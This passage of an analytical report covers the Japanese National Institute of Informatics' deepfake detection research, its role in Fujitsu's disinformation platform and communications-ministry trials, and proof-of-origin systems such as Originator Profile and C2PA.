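Phan and colleagues describe losses of up to 50 percent on unfamiliar generators or disasters, but in their own results ViT lost more than 80 percentage points on thunderstorms when the generator changed from SD 1.5 to PixArt. DINOv2, the best model in NII's tests on faces, detected at least 88 percent of fake earthquakes from new generators, but only 45 percent of fake fires from the generator it had trained on. So a new kind of scene can hurt detection as much as a new generator. ConvNeXt's perfect score on real thunderstorms means little because it classified almost everything as real. RINE looks robust on fakes, but it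 also flagged about half of the real photographs as fake.

The paper contains some errors. Its text gives ConvNeXt 98.1 percent on SD 1.5 thunderstorms and 49.7 percent on PixArt ones, while its table gives 9.84 and 0. Another detector, CGL, has identical results on three generators before and after retraining, which is very unlikely. The overall finding doesn't depend on these figures, because nearly every detector failed badly on some set of fakes.

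The training was also much narrower than a commercial developer would choose, so the drops show how detectors fail better than they show how often commercial products would fail. Some detectors did far better as released, without the earthquake training. In that form, ADOF caught at least 95 percent of the fakes in 15 of the 16 sets but flagged between 15 and 22 percent of the real photographs. DAE never flagged a real photograph but missed up to 65 percent of the fakes in a set. A newsroom covering an earthquake might prefer DAE, since dismissing a real picture of a collapsed building could delay help. The test did not include SYNTHETIQ VISION, which reportedly gained a function for disaster images that same month. The generators were also old by then, and the team expects fakes from newer ones to be harder to detect.

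### Visitors and personal posts

The Media Bias Group, an international team that uses software to study slanted news, has had researchers at NII for about a year. The German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) helped pay for the stay. The group names Echizen's laboratory, rather than the center, as its partner and says the two jointly offer doctoral and postdoctoral research posts (Media Bias Group, 2025).

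The group dated this announcement May 18, 2025, but the year is almost certainly a typo for 2026. The news list on the center's home page, which runs from newest to oldest, dates it May 18, 2026, and places it above Echizen's prize from March 2026. If 2026 is correct, the stay began around spring 2025.

Echizen was already working with the group by then. *NewsUnfold* (Hinterreiter, Wessel and colleagues, 2025) describes a news-reading website that they built with him and had presented in a preprint in July 2024. Programs that detect biased wording need many reliably labeled sentences to train on, but these are in short supply, and experts charge four to six euros to label each one. The website collects labels from readers instead. It colors sentences yellow if a classifier rates them as biased and gray if not, and readers click to agree or disagree.

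The team first tested the idea on 240 recruits and kept the data from 206. One group saw the colors on every sentence, another on every second sentence, and a control group saw none. Readers who saw all the colors responded to 93 percent of the sentences, compared with 81 percent for the second group and 87 percent for the control group. The team therefore used full coloring on the website, where visitors left about 2,000 judgments on 12 articles. Hinterreiter and colleagues found that these judgments matched expert labels 91 percent of the time. The readers also agreed with each other 26.31 percent more than the experts who labeled an earlier dataset. Adding the new labels to a classifier's training data raised its score by 2.49 percent, to 0.824 out of 1.

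The gain in agreement may be partly artificial, because readers who see a yellow sentence may accept the color. It is somewhat reassuring that readers in the trial who saw no colors matched the experts about equally well. The improvement in the classifier is small but more useful, because readers' labels cost so much less. NewsUnfold is about slanted wording in ordinary journalism, so it fits the center's aim of helping people make decisions rather than its work on synthetic media. Echizen and the group's Timo Spinde also co-wrote *Enhancing media literacy* (Spinde, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which studies whether marking biased passages teaches readers to notice bias themselves.

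Echizen's other foreign links are personal appointments. He sits on the scientific board of SBA Research, an information security research center in Vienna, and has held roles at IFIP, the international federation of computing societies. He was a visiting professor at two German universities, Freiburg in 2010 and Halle-Wittenberg in 2011, a decade before the center opened.

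## What is the center's part in Japan's response to AI disinformation after CREST?

Echizen and Yamagishi secured new funding well before the CREST FakeMedia grant was due to end in March 2026. In July 2024, NEDO, a public funder of industrial research, chose Fujitsu to lead a project on disinformation in which NII handles deepfakes. That September, JST selected Echizen's SYNTHETIQ X project. The government's K Program, which develops technologies important to economic security, funds both projects. Neither grant is in the center's name. JST lists Echizen under one of NII's ordinary research divisions, and NII is a subcontractor to Fujitsu on the other project.

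The K Program is less open than CREST. When choosing projects, JST looked at how applicants planned to manage research information and keep sensitive material confidential. Fujitsu said in its December 2025 midterm report to NEDO that it and its partners publish papers but withhold other know-how, and that they plan to patent core results that could give Japan an advantage. Under CREST, Echizen's policy was to release programs and datasets as well as papers, which makes it easier for outsiders to check detectors.

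### SYNTHETIQ X

SYNTHETIQ X was one of four projects that JST chose in September 2024 from a call for research on AI security. According to NII's *SYNTHETIQ X*, an online outline, it covers images, video, sound and text, as well as media that combine them. Echizen, in *SYNTHETIQ X*, the annual report for fiscal 2024, set out four aims and the work begun on each:

- Attack: the team studies how people could make fakes and use them. It started with three-dimensional deepfakes and with "master" 3D faces and voices, which extend its earlier work on artificial faces that match several people.
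- Defense: the team is looking for ways to locate the altered part of an item, and to keep a record of its origin that survives editing by AI.
- Prevention: the team wants to alter media before publication so that others can't collect them automatically as training data or generate fakes from them.
- A shared research platform: this will combine a large dataset of real and fake material with models for making, detecting and preventing fakes. The team began with the problem of keeping those models up to date.

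By March 2025 the team had only considered basic technical specifications. Echizen reported no dataset, finished model or accuracy figure, which is unsurprising for a project only months old. He also listed no principal co-investigators, whereas CREST FakeMedia had brought together three research groups. No annual report for fiscal 2025 appears to be public.

Echizen's use of the TSUBAME supercomputer in fiscal 2025 gives some idea of where the research is heading, although the work may not all belong to SYNTHETIQ X. *SYNTHETIQ TEXT* describes training a program to judge sentence by sentence whether AI wrote a text. His team also investigated whether deepfake detectors rely on shortcuts and treat some groups of people differently. *Fact Checking and Privacy Protection* reports a multilingual dataset of multimodal disinformation and a benchmark that sorts such material into eight classes.

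The plan to trace how a fake was made is more ambitious than scoring an image as real or fake. Suppose someone uses AI to add floodwater to a genuine photograph of a street. If a program marks the water and identifies the editing method, a fact-checker knows to look for an older picture of the street when it was dry. The program could also help investigators connect several fakes from one source. But it can identify only methods it has learned to recognize, and a forger can process the picture again to obscure the traces.

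Echizen's group had already tried prevention under CREST. Its 2021 method, FashionAdv, blended patterns from fashion images into people's clothes in photographs so that software failed to detect the people. According to Echizen, the patterns withstood JPEG compression much better than those of earlier methods, which matters because social networks compress uploads. But like the Cyber Vaccine, FashionAdv cannot protect pictures already online, and a developer could train new software to detect people despite the patterns.

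### The Fujitsu-led platform

The NEDO project is much larger than CREST FakeMedia and closer to practical use. Its budget of up to 6 billion yen for 2024 to 2027 is almost 19 times as large, although nine organizations share it. Fujitsu (2024) named its partners as NII, the electronics company NEC, Keio University, the Institute of Science Tokyo, the University of Tokyo, the University of Aizu, Nagoya Institute of Technology and Osaka University. Sasahara, who led one of the CREST groups, also works on the project.

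The partners want to judge whether a post is true, which is a different question from whether AI made it. After the Noto earthquake of January 2024, people passed off genuine footage of the 2011 tsunami as new. A perfect deepfake detector would have found nothing wrong with it. The platform therefore treats NII's result as one piece of evidence among several. For a post that shows a flooded street, it would work roughly like this:

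1. Separate programs analyze the post. NII's part judges whether AI made or altered the image, video or sound, where and by what method, and how confident it is. NEC's part describes the scene in words. Fujitsu's estimates where the photograph was taken and, from delays in network traffic, where the sender is.
2. A system designed by Keio and Fujitsu stores the findings as linked statements, each with a subject, predicate, object, time and place. It can add evidence from elsewhere, such as a public camera near the street. Osaka University's program chooses which cameras or sensors to consult.
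3. A Japanese language model from Fujitsu looks for contradictions among the statements, then gives a verdict and explains it. If the camera shows a dry road at the same hour, the post is probably false.
4. Programs from the Institute of Science Tokyo, the University of Tokyo and Aizu estimate the post's impact. They follow how Japanese-language posts spread on X and rank them by the number of posts, the length of the repost chains and the speed. A town office could use this to decide which rumor to deny first.

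This design should make mistakes by NII's detector less harmful, because evidence from a camera or a location check can outweigh them if the language model weights each finding correctly. Early in a disaster there may be little other evidence, so a confident but wrong "deepfake" result could discredit a genuine call for help.

Yamagishi presented NII's work at the project's launch, which Fujitsu covered in *富士通と産学組織が9者で共創し、世界初の偽情報対策プラットフォームの構築を開始* (2024). He cited psychological research in which people judged some AI-made faces to be real more often than actual photographs, and were often confident when wrong. Fujitsu planned to open the platform first to local governments and fact-checking groups, and to members of the public only after media literacy training, because it feared the platform might otherwise harm them.

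Fujitsu wrote in the midterm report that NII's detector now handled general images, including disaster scenes, as well as faces. This makes it more credible that SYNTHETIQ VISION gained a disaster function in June 2026. NII had also built a speech detector that worked on unfamiliar generators and a method for finding the fake passage in a long recording. Fujitsu called the speech detector highly accurate but gave no figure. The only accuracy it reported was for its own check of written claims, which reached at best 88 percent on a question-answering task that requires background knowledge. This result is weak evidence of how often the whole platform would judge a real post correctly.

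By then, Fujitsu had built a first version and begun trials with public bodies and private organizations. No results from these trials appear to be public. The schedule seems to have slipped. In October 2024, Fujitsu expected to finish the system by the end of fiscal 2025, but in the midterm report it set a 2027 target for a system that organizations could use in their daily work.

Fujitsu also runs Frontria, an international consortium separate from the NEDO project. It had 57 members at its launch in December, some of them undisclosed (Imai, 2025, *Fujitsu establishes international consortium to tackle disinformation/misinformation and new AI risks*). It had around 70 in March (Sagasaki, 2026, *Japan leads global collaboration to combat AI disinformation*) and 76 by the end of May (Government of Japan, 2026, *Building Trust in the Age of AI*). NII's membership is unconfirmed, as a full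 list of members does not appear to be public. Imai named Shin'ichi Arakawa of Osaka University, who also works on the NEDO project, as a participating expert, but nobody from NII.

### Advice and trials for the communications ministry

Echizen also advised on policy more directly, as a member of the communications ministry's expert panel on keeping online information healthy from November 2023 to September 2024. He told the panel that automatic detection and fact-checking could become indispensable, because people cannot check everything by hand. But he doubted that detectors could reliably handle such a wide range of generators. Developers must keep retraining the detectors, and it is expensive to do so without losing accuracy on older fakes.

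He asked for joint trials with industry, because many research datasets do not reflect real conditions, and for social media platforms and AI companies to give researchers data. He also asked who would choose the "reliable sources" for automatic fact-checking and keep them up to date, a question the Fujitsu-led project now faces. He placed some hope in watermarks that AI companies would embed in everything their systems make. A year later, he repeated this advice in a talk but added that watermarks have problems too.

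The ministry paid for the kind of trial Echizen wanted. From July 2024 to March 2025, the Japanese company DataGrid generated fakes while NII and Nagoya University developed detectors centered on SYNTHETIQ VISION. Two fact-checking organizations and the newspaper company Nikkei tried the resulting tool. DataGrid reported these results:

| Test material | Result | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faces from older and newer generators | 97% | 100% minus equal error rate |
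| Faces from commercial services | 98% | Accuracy |
| Japanese speech with noise, echo or compression | 98–99.8% | 100% minus equal error rate |
| Disaster photographs partly altered by AI | 90.4% | Accuracy |
| Other images from commercial services | 89% | Accuracy |
| Videos from Sora, Veo 2 and similar generators | 87% | Detection accuracy |

The partners built these test sets themselves, so the results are probably better than the tool would achieve elsewhere. On the disaster photographs, an existing detector scored 64.4 percent before the team retrained it for that kind of editing and 90.4 percent afterward. The set held only 1,668 pictures, half of them real. Elsewhere in the same report, DataGrid also gave a figure of 90 percent for Japanese speech and didn't explain the difference. The speech detector still needed more work before SYNTHETIQ VISION's customers could use it.

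If 1 picture in 1,000 were fake, routine screening would raise about 31 false alarms for each fake caught, even with 97 percent accuracy on faces, though fact-checkers mostly examine pictures that are already suspicious. Discussions with the fact-checkers and Nikkei shaped the tool. Besides scoring a picture, it can search for earlier copies, which would have helped with the old tsunami footage.

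DataGrid found that accuracy sometimes fell on output from generators released during the project, as Echizen had warned. The company received ministry funding again in fiscal 2025, for an app to help social media users check posts. The ministry's program for a results event in March 2026 listed 14 technology projects and six research groups. It did not name NII, although NII may have had a smaller role in one of the projects.

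### The case for a Japanese detector

Echizen argues that Japan should have its own detector because a foreign supplier could withdraw or limit its service. In his 2023 interview with NII Today, he compared detectors with large language models, for which calls for a Japanese version were growing. If Japan relied on a foreign detector and lost access to it, the country would have no defense of its own until someone built one.

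This argument would hold even if foreign detectors were more accurate. A city that lost its detector during an election would be better off with a slightly less accurate one that still worked. A company can also install NII's program on its own servers, which suits sensitive material, although some foreign software allows this too.

DataGrid's trial seems to support the argument on accuracy as well, but it was not neutral, because DataGrid was looking for kinds of fakes that foreign tools found difficult. Three unnamed foreign tools scored 21, 58 and 75 percent on pictures of people, and 29, 44 and 65 percent on other images. DataGrid did not state how many pictures it used, or whether NII's detector was tested on the same ones. The figures also look unreliable. The weakest tool supposedly caught 0 percent of the fake people, yet 21 percent of the pictures it flagged were fake, which is possible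 only if a few correct detections were rounded down to 0. A fair comparison would run SYNTHETIQ VISION and leading commercial detectors on the same recent material, and nobody appears to have published one.

The case for a Japanese institute doing this work is strongest for speech, where language matters much more than it does for faces. DataGrid reported that existing detectors had been trained mainly on English and Chinese, and that none handled Japanese properly. Foreign companies have less reason to fix this than a Japanese institute does.

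NII's independence also has limits. The face detector in the trial used Meta's DINOv2. Meta can hardly withdraw the copies NII already has, so the detector would keep working even if relations between the two worsened. But detectors go out of date quickly, and NII would have to find or build a replacement if Meta didn't release its next model.

Other Japanese organizations besides NII also supply detectors. Fujitsu has its own deepfake video detector, with a reported detection rate of 97 percent. NEC and several smaller companies developed detection tools with ministry funding in fiscal 2025. These alternatives make it less likely that a foreign supplier could leave Japan defenseless, but they also weaken the case for relying on NII's program in particular. The Fujitsu-led platform connects its parts through web interfaces, so its operators could replace one detector with another or use several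 together. This protects against losing a supplier better than depending on any single program, Japanese or foreign.

### Proof of origin

Another approach is to help honest publishers prove that their material is theirs, instead of trying to recognize every fake. Originator Profile, a Japanese system developed by a research association of the same name, does this for websites, news articles and advertisements. An industry association or certification body first confirms that an organization exists and checks details such as its address and editorial policy. The organization then receives a digitally signed profile, which it attaches to each item it publishes along with a certificate for that item. A reader's browser checks both. The certificate specifies where the item may appear, so a fraudster cannot simply copy it to a fake site.

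This method has an advantage over detection because it works however good the latest generator is. It checks only whether an item, such as a mayor's evacuation notice, carries a valid signature. The signature shows who published the item, but not whether it is true. Its absence proves nothing, since a resident filming a flood from a window will not have a certified profile. Readers also will not notice missing signatures until the system is common. By March 2026, the developers had tested it with trial certificates and a simulated advertising market.

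C2PA, an international standard for signed records of a file's origin, can cover some of that eyewitness material. NTT Docomo Business tested a phone camera function that adds such a record when someone takes a picture. Two fact-checking companies also used the company's tool on mock social media posts. They judged at least 85 percent of the posts correctly and spent at least 15 percent less time checking them. The time saving is modest, and the results may not carry over to a real emergency, in which most pictures have no signature.

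It is also unclear how much an "AI-made" label helps the public. Researchers at the University of Tokyo showed AI-generated videos containing either accurate or false claims to 5,443 people in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and Indonesia. A small label made viewers less certain, and a prominent warning made them trust the videos somewhat less, but neither helped them tell accurate videos from false ones. This was partly due to the study's design, since AI had made all the videos and the label could not show which were false. A correct result from SYNTHETIQ VISION likewise does not show viewers whether a video's claims are accurate.

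A signature is therefore the better protection for an official notice, while a detector is more useful for an anonymous clip, especially alongside evidence from cameras and other sources. Echizen's plans include both detection and proof of origin, since SYNTHETIQ X is working on origin records that survive editing by AI. Proof of origin would also leave Japan reliant on foreign suppliers, because NTT Docomo Business wants phone makers and operating system developers, in Japan and abroad, to build its signing function into their products as standard.
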